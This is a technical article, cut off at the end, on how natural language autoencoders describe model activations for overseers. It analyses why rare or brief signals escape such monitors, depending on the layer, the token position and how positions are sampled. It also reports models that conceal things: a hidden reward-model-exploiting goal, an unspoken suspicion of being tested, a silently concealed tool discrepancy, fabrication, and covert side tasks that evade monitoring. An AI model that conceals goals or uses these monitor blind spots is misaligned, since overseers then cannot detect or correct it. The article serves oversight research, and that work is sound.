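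At 3.7 bits per token, a 150-token description carries around 550 bits, and one at the 500-token limit that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used carries around 1,850. These figures are rough because descriptions differ from short stories and some of their entropy comes from arbitrary choices of wording. The table shows the highest FVE possible at each number of bits if activations were isotropic Gaussian vectors with 3,584 components.

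| Text | Bits | Highest possible FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens, any wording | 210 | 0.08 |
| 150 tokens of ordinary English | 550 | 0.19 |
| 500 tokens of ordinary English | 1,850 | 0.51 |
| 150 tokens, any wording | 2,600 | 0.63 |

Actual NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8, and Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor reached 0.64 from only 12 tokens of source text. That is eight times the ceiling in the table, even though Qwen3-8B's vectors contain slightly more than 3,584 numbers and so should be harder to rebuild.

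Real activations must therefore be very far from isotropic Gaussian vectors. Either most of their variance lies along relatively few directions, or they fall into clusters that a few words can identify, or both. This structure is why NLAs can work. It also makes a high FVE easier to get than the size of the vector suggests. The 12-token result indicates that much of the variance reflects the most recent words, so a safety-relevant state that doesn't show up in those words can account for only part of the remaining variance.

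When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed descriptions to two or three sentences, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell substantially, so reconstruction draws on many details in the description.

### How much text fits in a vector

Other researchers have studied the reverse, how much text one vector can store. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, froze a language model and placed a single adjustable vector before a text. They optimized the vector separately for each text until the model could predict the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector stored 1,568 tokens at 99% accuracy.

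The limit depended on how predictable the text was, not on its length. Kuratov and colleagues measured the information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's total prediction loss on the text. For passages from books, the gain was about 4,900 bits. For random words, which the model can't predict on its own, the vector stored only 792 tokens, but the gain was still about 4,500 bits. Both are a small fraction of the 65,536 bits that the vector's 4,096 16-bit numbers could hold in principle.

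A vector can hold about nine times as much information as 150 tokens of ordinary English, but natural activations may not hold this much in any useful sense. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the stored texts are fragile. Kuratov and colleagues had measured accuracy while giving the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. When the model had to continue from its own output, it recovered only about 40% of the tokens on average, because one early mistake ruined everything after it.

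Tarasov and colleagues instead added one token at a time and moved on only after the model could reproduce the whole text so far. With this method, the model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens exactly. But placing such a vector before a task made the model do worse on multiple-choice questions, even with the original text still in view, and left it almost unable to generate correct answers. They conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting the text and does not encode the text's content in a form the model can use elsewhere.

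A vector's bit count is a poor measure of what an overseer misses by reading a description of it. The description could omit thousands of bits about word order and punctuation without harming oversight. More worryingly, it could omit only a few bits and still leave out a fact the overseer needs.

### A rare flag

Suppose an activation contains a flag that is on in 1% of cases, such as a suspicion that the user is a tester. Its entropy is −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or 0.08 bits. If the verbalizer always mentioned the flag when it was on, omitting it would indicate that it was off, so the other 99% of cases would need no extra words. Mentioning it would take only log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which is about two tokens of ordinary English and fits easily in a 150-token description.

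Suppose the flag shifts the activation, which has length 1, by 0.1 in some direction. When the flag is on, the shift accounts for 0.1², or 1%, of the activation's squared length. Over all activations, the shift adds a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1², or about 0.0001. If the total variance is close to 1, that is 0.01% of it. A verbalizer that reported the flag perfectly would raise FVE by at most 0.0001, which is too little to distinguish an NLA that did this from one that never mentioned the flag.

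An ideal code might still include the flag, because it removes 1% of the squared length using only 6.6 bits, but an NLA is not an ideal code. Stating the flag clearly in English takes perhaps ten tokens that could describe the topic or the next word instead. The verbalizer also has to produce the right phrase by chance before reinforcement learning can make it more likely. The reconstructor has to learn what the phrase implies for the vector, and it can learn this from only one in a hundred activations.

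The 1% also has to be the flag's frequency in the NLA's training data, which may not resemble the setting the overseer is worried about. Bazzani and Mossing trained on activations from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and a model reading a web page has few opportunities to hide a mistake from a supervisor. If the flag is on once in 10,000 training activations, it contributes about a hundredth as much variance as before. If it is never on, training doesn't reward the verbalizer for reporting it, and the overseer has to rely on the verbalizer to generalize. During reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took half of the vectors for their open-model NLAs from chat data, which should help with states that arise in conversation.

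Denamganaï's tests on a released NLA verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B support this. Changing one token of a description moved the reconstructed vector by 1.6 degrees on average, when it was already about 22 degrees from the true activation. A single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence about the model's intentions, but its effect on the vector is small compared with the NLA's existing error.

Denamganaï proposes a general principle without proving it. In an NLA that minimizes reconstruction error, the information a description carries about whether a claim is true should be limited by how much the content behind the claim contributes to that error. If the content contributes nothing, the description should carry no information about the claim's truth. This seems too strong when the description has space to spare, because an extra true sentence would not harm the reconstruction. The principle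 fits the Gaussian example well as an account of what training pushes toward when space is tight.

### The information bottleneck

The alternative is to decide in advance what matters. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, replaces squared error with information about a chosen target *Y*. The encoder minimizes

*I*(*H*;*Z*) − β *I*(*Z*;*Y*)

Here *I*(*H*;*Z*) is the information the description *Z* keeps about the state *H*, *I*(*Z*;*Y*) is the information it gives about the target *Y*, and β sets how many bits of description we accept for one bit about the target. When β is low, the best description is empty. As β rises, the best description grows, but it adds only information relevant to *Y*.

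If we apply this to the activation with four components and let *Y* depend only on the suspicion of a test, the bottleneck uses every bit for the suspicion and none for topic, next words or tone. The residual information about *Y* can fall to almost nothing, while FVE can never exceed 0.003. For the rare flag, the ideal description is a single word, "on" or "off", which carries 0.08 bits on average. No description could convey the flag fully in fewer bits, since by the data processing inequality *Z* can't carry more information about *Y* than it carries about *H*. *Learning is Forgetting* notes that many targets require more bits than this minimum.

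Researchers have used the same framework to study human languages. *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* describes a speaker who turns a meaning into words and a listener who reconstructs the meaning, much as a verbalizer and a reconstructor do with an activation. But the error for the speaker and listener is the divergence between the meaning intended and the meaning understood, while the error for an NLA is the distance between two vectors. Two activations can be very close as vectors and still differ in what an overseer would call their meaning.

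The drawback is that somebody has to choose *Y* and supply labels for it, as with the questions that train an activation oracle.

A compromise might be to measure the reconstruction error by how much it changes the target model's output, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* does in its formula for a network layer. This would weight each component by its effect on the output rather than its size, and it would need no labels. But it would probably still give too little weight to a plan that affects nothing until much later in the conversation.

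### When longer training removes useful content

Training an NLA for longer could make its descriptions less useful to an overseer even as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing trained four versions of an NLA for Qwen3-8B, three times each with different random seeds, and tested all 12 runs at intervals over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 iterations, but scores on the math problems and the test of historical period then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

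The mathematics test used 4,913 competition problems. For each problem, the verbalizer described the activation at the last token before the answer five times. The NLA passed if a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided that at least one of the five descriptions mentioned a plausible way for the model to have solved the problem. The judge could not check whether the model had used that method, so a pass does not confirm that the description was correct.

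The historical test used 996 prose excerpts written between 1700 and 1920, after any that stated or directly implied their date were removed. The verbalizer described activations at four random positions in each excerpt, and the judge assigned the descriptions to one of three periods, with the correct period known in each case.

Bazzani and Mossing consider three reasons why a description might lack useful information, and each has a counterpart in the theory. The first is that the activation doesn't contain the information, so *I*(*Y*;*H*) is small. They suspect this for guessing a blogger's age and for telling whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, two tests on which neither longer training nor a better design helped. Whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without it, and a single activation may hold little information about that. Blog posts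 may also reveal little about age, since even Opus 4.8 did much worse on age than on historical period or native language when it read the texts themselves.

A description can also omit information that the activation contains because training doesn't reward the verbalizer for reporting it. This is the proposed explanation for the fall in the mathematics and history scores. The verbalizer can achieve a low reconstruction error by faithfully describing what the model is doing, but it can also do so by quoting the source text. With more training, the details that help reconstruction most may displace the rest.

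The data processing inequality supports this reading. The descriptions at iterations 100 and 500 came from the same kind of activations, so whatever the earlier ones revealed about an excerpt's period must have been in the activations all along. The later verbalizer either left it out or expressed it in a form the judge could not use, for instance by quoting an old-fashioned phrase without mentioning its age, so an overseer would have learned less from the later descriptions.

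The remaining possibility is that training does reward the information, but the NLA hasn't yet learned to report it. Scores kept rising for most of the 500 iterations on both the Taboo game and a test of whether descriptions mention a concept that researchers had added to the activations. In these cases the NLA was still short of the best it could do, and more training or better optimization should help.

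The decline has not appeared everywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks, and scores generally rose with FVE, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The length of the descriptions may help explain this, since they could be more than three times as long, leaving more room for details of minor value. The choice of tasks may also have helped, because they concerned things that a capable reader could work out from the input text, which training on reconstruction tends to favor. Nobody has yet run the mathematics and history tests on the Claude NLAs, so it isn't clear which difference matters more.

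An overseer choosing which version of an NLA to use therefore can't safely rely on FVE. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, the last version had the best reconstruction, but the version that revealed most about hidden mathematical reasoning came hundreds of iterations earlier. They recommend testing NLAs on many different tasks, particularly ones that resemble real audits and have known answers. They also note that their verbalizers had to help rebuild the vector at only one layer and one token. Even the versions that received activations from 28 layers may have left out useful information from the other 27 if it did not improve that reconstruction.

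## What is missed by reading one layer and one position

Even a perfect description of an activation would cover only one layer at one token position. The model's next words depend on activations at many layers and positions, and the suspicion or goal behind those words may be in one that nobody described. An overseer is therefore more likely to miss a suspicion or goal that is present at only a few layers and positions.

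### How content bypasses the reading point

Suppose a verbalizer reads layer 24 at the last token of a prompt. The layers above still have attention steps to run. In simplified form, each one adds this update to the vector at position *t*:

*a*(*t*) = Σ α(*t*,*s*) *W h*(*s*), summed over positions *s* up to *t*

The weight α(*t*,*s*) is the share of attention that position *t* gives to position *s*, and *W* is a fixed matrix. A description of *h*(*t*) doesn't cover the other vectors in the sum, so a fact can stay at an earlier token until, say, layer 30 and still reach the last token in time for the answer.

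Later tokens can also bypass the layer and position being read. Each new token starts at the first layer, and at every layer it can draw on earlier tokens' vectors at that layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) notes that a small change at one layer and position spreads through the remaining layers to the final vectors at that position and every later one.

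Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an example of this in Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had attended back to that result when it replied. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account. The descriptions referred to deception or an incorrect result only at the token where the model gave its answer, so an overseer who stopped reading one token earlier would have found no sign that the model had noticed the discrepancy.

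### The choice of layer

The audit of the reward-exploiting Haiku 3.5 depended on reading the right layer, since only descriptions from the verbalizer just before the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tried to change the rhyme in the rabbit couplet. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description, used the reconstructor to turn the edited text into an activation, and substituted it for the original at the end of the first line. With an NLA two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.6, this did not change the rhyme. With an NLA for Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan, the model consistently wrote "mouse". The two models may also plan differently, so layer is not the only possible explanation.

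Content can become readable suddenly from one layer to the next. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open models 2,256 factual questions and recorded the vector at the last prompt token after every layer. Rana averaged the vectors from questions that had received the same answer, such as Argentina, then checked whether a new question's vector was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The other three models made a similar jump within one layer, between 62% and 71% of the way through their layers.

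For Qwen2.5-7B, the jump from 28% to 67% came at layer 20 of 28, which is at or next to the layer that kitft's public verbalizer reads. A verbalizer trained a few layers lower might have missed many of the same answers. But Rana notes that trained classifiers show no such jump, so some of the information is probably present in earlier layers, in a form that distance to an average doesn't pick up.

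Rana also tried to correct wrong answers by moving the vector toward the average vector for the right answer. This worked in at most 1% of cases before the jump, but in 83% to 97% near the end of the network. Rana suggests, but did not test, that the answer arrives from other tokens at the jump and overwrites anything added earlier. If so, an overseer reading a layer before the jump would need to look at a different token.

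A verbalizer can also miss content by reading a layer that is too late. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a tool that lists the words a vector makes a model more likely to say, now or later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists were mostly uninterpretable for the first third of the layers. When a prompt asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top in the middle layers. In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaced them.

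The middle layers are not always best, though. Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard NLA only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. It named six of the 20 secret words in the Taboo game more reliably from early-layer activations. It also reported a concept injected at layer 12 more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found a different pattern with oracles and other target models. In Qwen3.6-27B, secret words were readable from about layer 37 to layer 58, and accuracy before layer 28 was no better than chance. In Gemma-3-27B, the readable range was layers 31 to 59.

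Averages over many tasks hide this variation. Bauer and colleagues found that, across their whole benchmark, oracles for Qwen3-8B did best with activations from layer 22, 62% of the way through the model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports a mild advantage for the middle-to-late layers of Qwen3-4B. These results are a sensible guide when an overseer can read only one layer and doesn't know what to look for, but the reward-model idea and the six secret words would both have been easier to find at an earlier layer.

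### The choice of token

In Anthropic's blackmail test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of the model's internal states at 50 random tokens from each response, and these revealed suspicion less often than the model's own words did. Sampling explains part of the gap, because the written suspicion filled only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The suspicion may have been represented at other tokens or layers, or the verbalizer may have left it out to fit other content in its limited space.

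*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly useful descriptions are spread across tokens. The researchers used the released NLAs for four open models to describe every token of several thousand short transcripts, which produced 4.7 million descriptions. A judge model then classified each description by whether it was about the threat under investigation. In three of the four datasets, only 1% to 30% of the descriptions were about the threat.

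The lowest rates came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest model responses. About 1% of descriptions for Gemma-3-27B and 2% for Llama-3.3-70B indicated deception. Within the replies, the rate was eight or nine times as high when the model was lying, but still only 3% to 5%. About two-thirds of the Llama descriptions that indicated deception came from system messages. Nearly all of these were in conversations where the system message told the model to lie, so an overseer could have learned about those cases by reading the prompt.

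Secret words were easier to find. Torrielli and colleagues found the word in descriptions of 14% to 27% of positions, depending on the model. For Llama-3.3-70B, it appeared more often in descriptions of positions in the user's message than in the model's reply, so it was readable before the model had given any hints. For Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing found it far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Mentions of reward-model bias in the Haiku 3.5 audit also clustered at that token.

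Other content may be spread over several tokens, so that no single activation is enough to recover it. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it was given only the last activation and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. The higher score also beat Qwen3-8B's own score on the same question with the full text in view. False claims also fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied.

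### The cost of covering a transcript

Describing every token would remove the need to choose one. But at about 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript (roughly the practical limit for full coverage) would need 5 million tokens of description for a single layer. The released open-model verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation, so they would still need 1.3 million tokens to cover the same transcript.

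Overseers therefore sample, and random samples easily miss brief signals. Suppose a suspicion is readable at 10 positions in a transcript of 5,000, and the overseer has 50 random positions described. Each of the 10 positions has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all of them is

C(4990, 50) / C(5000, 50) ≈ (1 − 50/5000)¹⁰ = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions from *n*. An even chance of catching the suspicion would take about 335 descriptions, and a 95% chance would take about 1,300, or 650,000 tokens of text. These figures assume that the verbalizer always reports the suspicion when it reads a position where it is readable. If it does so only 30% of the time, the chance of missing the suspicion with 50 samples rises to 97%. If the suspicion were readable at 500 positions, 50 samples would include none of them only about 0.5%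 of the time.

The overseer can do better by choosing positions deliberately. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick tokens using only the layout of the chat: who was speaking, whether the token belonged to the input, the reply or the formatting between them, and how far along it was. An audit succeeded if at least one description mentioned the threat. On one set of prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in the input), describing the 5% of tokens the classifier picked achieved 99.5% of the success rate of describing every token, compared with 76.1% for a random 5%. For secret words, the figures were 95.8% and 59.4%. On Liars' Bench, where the evidence was more scattered, the classifier reached 81.3%.

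In 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, the layout also predicted useful positions better than any single measure of the model's computation, such as how surprising a token was. But the classifier was trained on descriptions already labeled for the same threat, and the threat in each dataset appeared in a predictable part of the conversation. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens. An overseer looking for an unfamiliar problem in a long coding session has no such labels, and the relevant moment could be almost anywhere.

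### Giving the verbalizer more activations

Another option is to put more of the grid into each description. Most of the cost comes from writing, so a verbalizer that receives 28 activations and writes one description costs much less than 28 separate descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing's multilayer NLA receives the vectors from layers 8 to 35 at one token:

(*h*₈(*t*), *h*₉(*t*), …, *h*₃₅(*t*))

The reconstructor still has to rebuild only *h*₂₄(*t*). The multilayer NLA was better than the standard one at naming the six secret words that were clearer in early layers and at reporting concepts injected at layer 12. On the other tests it did about as well or better. Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reward the verbalizer for describing other layers by having the reconstructor rebuild layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 as well as 24. Neither of their two designs for this showed a clear benefit, which may be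 because the tests did not require content missing from layer 24.

To include other positions, Bazzani and Mossing added a small attention step of their own. It compares the current layer-24 vector with each earlier one and produces a weighted average of the earlier vectors:

*z*(*t*) = Σ α(*s*) *B h*₂₄(*s*), summed over positions *s* before *t*

α(*s*) ∝ exp(τ · cos(*h*₂₄(*t*), *A h*₂₄(*s*)))

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The matrices *A* and *B* and the number τ are learned along with the verbalizer. *A* determines which earlier positions count as relevant, *B* determines what to take from them, and a larger τ concentrates the average on the best matches. The weights α(*s*) add up to 1, and *z*(*t*) joins the 28 layer vectors as a 29th input.

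The attention step improved scores on identifying a book's historical period and made little difference elsewhere. That fits the task, because clues to a period are scattered through a text and one average can combine them. The version that received 12 neighboring activations separately also did better on this test, despite copying more heavily. The attention step is more compact, but it has to compress everything before the current token into one vector. Its weights also depend on the current token, so it may not pick out an earlier suspicion that has little to do with what the model is writing now.

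### Averaging over a window

Bazzani and Mossing also trained a multiscale NLA, which can describe a whole stretch of text at once. Its input is the average of the activations in a window of *w* tokens:

*h̄*ₗ(*t*) = (1/*w*) Σ *h*ₗ(*t*−*i*) / ‖*h*ₗ(*t*−*i*)‖, summed over *i* from 0 to *w*−1

Dividing each vector by its length keeps a few unusually long vectors from dominating the average. The verbalizer receives these averages for layers 8 to 35, and the reconstructor rebuilds the one for layer 24. In training, 75% of examples used a single token and the rest used windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. With 256-token windows, only 20 descriptions cover a 5,000-token transcript.

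They tested how window size affects the detection of secret words and of silent fabrication, in which a model invents information without saying so. For the fabrication test, they built 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier or checking a status, that were impossible because required information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B reliably made up the missing value and did not disclose this. For each case, the NLA produced 48 descriptions of a window centered near the end of the invented value. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each description from 0 to 10 for how clearly it indicated fabrication, with 7 or more counting as detection. Successful descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts without fabrication, the judge wrongly reported it about 1% of the time.

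Averaging over a wider window of tokens made secret words steadily harder to recover. Fabrication became easier to detect as the window grew, until the window extended beyond the invented text and detection declined. Bazzani and Mossing attribute the difference to how many neighboring positions carry the signal. The signal for the secret word was concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn, so each additional token diluted it. Every part of an invented value was about equally likely to reveal the fabrication, so averaging over that span kept the signal and canceled out details specific to each token.

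In a simple model, a signal has strength 1 at each of *m* neighboring positions, and unrelated content adds independent noise of strength 1 at every position. Averaging over a window of *w* positions reduces the noise to 1/√*w*. While the window fits inside the signal, the signal keeps its full strength, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √*w*. Once the window is wider than the signal, the signal's strength falls to *m*/*w* and the ratio becomes *m*/√*w*. The ratio is highest when the window is as wide as the signal.

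| Width of signal | *w* = 1 | *w* = 4 | *w* = 16 | *w* = 64 | *w* = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 16 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 256 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Real neighboring activations share a topic and a style, so their noise is not independent and averaging helps less than the table suggests. Averaging also preserves this shared content, so a description of a wide window may mostly be about the topic.

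Under the same model, averaging over windows of 16 tokens could make a suspicion present at 10 of 5,000 positions easier to detect, depending on where those positions are. If they are adjacent and fall inside one window, the ratio is 10/√16, or 2.5, and 313 windows cover the whole transcript. Describing 313 random tokens would require as many descriptions but would include at least one of the 10 positions only 48% of the time. If the 10 positions are far apart, each window contains at most one of them, and the ratio drops to 0.25.

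Training on averages helped the NLA use them. At wide windows, the multiscale version recovered more secret words and injected concepts than the multilayer version. The fabrication results are less certain, because they varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use them to compare NLA designs. The researchers also knew where each fabrication was and placed the window on it, whereas an overseer would have to search for it.

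An overseer rarely knows in advance how many tokens a signal spans, so it makes sense to combine window sizes. Covering a 5,000-token transcript with windows of 16, 64 and 256 tokens takes about 410 descriptions. The overseer could then describe a few individual tokens separately, starting with the first token of each assistant turn, where averaging would hide a secret word.

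## Goals, beliefs about being tested and concealed knowledge

A good reading point helps only if the verbalizer's output includes what the overseer needs to know. For hidden goals, the best evidence comes from the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose goal is to exploit flaws in reward models. Researchers trained that goal into the model, so they know what an audit should find.

### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

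Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from a large body of text that included fabricated documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt someone, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

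An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then audited the model. The agent could always talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. To succeed, it had to show that the model knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models, not just notice a habit such as putting chocolate in recipes.

Anthropic reports that when the auditor had no training data to search, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for something that set off a bias, such as a recipe, and generated descriptions across the response, some of which contained phrases such as "known reward model biases".

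These rates are low, but an overseer can run the auditor more than once. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would produce at least one success 75% of the time. At a rate of 3%, they would do so 26% of the time. In a real audit, the overseer would still have to pick out a correct report without knowing the answer in advance.

Both the NLA and the sparse autoencoder were trained only on generic text, without the fabricated documents. In an earlier audit of the same model by Bricken and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder had helped only when its training data included those documents. The NLA had an advantage because its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the Oxford paper. The verbalizer might therefore have received an activation about chocolate in a recipe and added the idea of reward-model bias itself.

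The result from the later layer is some evidence against this. Verbalizers there mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them, and a verbalizer that could make the connection from its own knowledge should have been able to make it from those activations too. An auditor who only wants the root cause has little reason to care whether the phrase came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, but the difference matters a great deal for determining whether the goal influenced a particular response.

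The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks the auditor found. This is unsurprising, since an activation from a conversation about omelettes probably contains nothing about doctors. The auditor has to ask a medical question to find the medical bias, and the answer may then reveal the bias without the NLA. The descriptions did link a quirk the auditor had already seen to the reason behind it.

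When auditors could search all the training data, they did better with an NLA than without one. When they had only the data from the first stage, the NLA added nothing, because they searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. These auditors even did better than those with all the data, who tended to assume that the problem came from the second stage and looked there. An NLA therefore helps most when an auditor can't search the relevant data or searches the wrong part of it. Anthropic adds that a real model's hidden goal might come from very rare data, or from no particular data at all.

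The grading may have favored the NLA, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended the earlier study's rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is the kind an NLA provides. They thought the old rules gave such evidence too little credit, and they applied the new rules equally to auditors using a sparse autoencoder. Those auditors found features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

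### Unspoken suspicion of a test

The evidence on evaluation awareness is less direct, because no one can train a known belief about being tested into a production model and then check for it. In one transcript of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But a description of its activations contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

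To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the target model's responses in each transcript. A grading model checked every description for signs that the target model recognized a test. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description was positive. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

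They applied this measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For comparison, they used coding sessions inside Anthropic, ordinary user conversations, and conversations Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The flagged conversations are a harder comparison because they can look like safety tests.

By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% from a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. It was 4% in the internal coding sessions, or two out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It wrote this in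 more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

Counting a transcript as aware on the strength of one description in 50 makes rare mentions look common. If each description has an independent chance *p* of mentioning a test, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

A rate of 26% then requires a *p* of only 0.6%. Mentions probably cluster in a few transcripts, so *p* could be higher, but most descriptions of SWE-bench transcripts may still not mention a test.

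The same formula limits how often the grading model can be wrong. If it had falsely flagged 3% of descriptions, 78% of ordinary conversations would have counted as aware, but fewer than 1% did. Errors could still be more common on the evaluations. The hard part of the grading was distinguishing descriptions that referred to a test from those that only described a task formatted like one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to change the model's awareness of being tested. In one experiment, they took two matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested, and computed the difference between the resulting activations at every layer. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, during six evaluations. On all six, adding it raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered the measure, including on two evaluations where the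 model never wrote about being tested.

In another experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. A multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is good for comparing evaluations or conditions, but they don't take a score of 20% to mean that the model thinks it is being tested a fifth of the time.

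Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take much less compute. But the question might prompt the model to connect clues it had not connected while responding, and the model might not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to the first problem because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation. They also think it may report honestly when the target model would not, since its training rewards it for conveying the activation.

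### Recognizing a format and believing in a test

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes evaluations from real use, but they object to calling it a belief. A state that encoded artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would also be more common in evaluations and weaken when the prompts became more realistic.

Some of the descriptions support their reading. "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions) both counted as showing awareness. A model could recognize the style of a question without forming a view about who was asking it or why. The sentence about a constructed scenario comes closer to a suspicion about the situation, but nobody has independently confirmed that the model had that suspicion.

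The realism test can't settle the matter, because rewriting a prompt changes both how artificial it looks and how likely it is to be a test. The experiment with the added vector is somewhat more informative because it started from an explicit statement about testing, which needn't look artificial. However, the researchers added the vector to the same activations that the verbalizer read, so more mentions of testing may show only that the verbalizer can detect the vector.

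A more decisive experiment would vary the evidence that the model is being tested independently of the prompt's format. Researchers could pair a benchmark question with convincing evidence that a real person needs the answer, or an ordinary-looking conversation with convincing evidence that it is a test. If the descriptions changed with the evidence while the format stayed the same, a belief about being tested would explain them better than the format would.

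How a state affects the model's behavior matters more to an overseer than what the state is called. A model that recognizes a benchmark but behaves as it otherwise would has not undermined the test. Anthropic's recent system cards have moved toward examining these effects. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always voice. Its interpretability analyses also indicated that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive.

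The most recent figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the automated audit for that release, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

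This is a stricter standard than one mention in 50 descriptions, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. It also relies on the judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The criticism seems fair, because a judge can find a plausible connection between a suspicion and a choice that the model would have made anyway. Testing that connection requires suppressing the suspicion and seeing whether the choice changes.

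Overseers may soon have to rely more on this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the best the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic considers these results weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Changing a reward to a penalty

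Researchers can test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in the experiment where they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the system prompt and almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations did.

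The researchers chose the token that closed the statement of the reward, generated a description there, and changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout. The reconstructor converted both versions into vectors. If *z* is the original description and *z*′ the edited one, the difference between them is

Δ = AR(*z*′) − AR(*z*)

They then moved the model's activation at that token in this direction:

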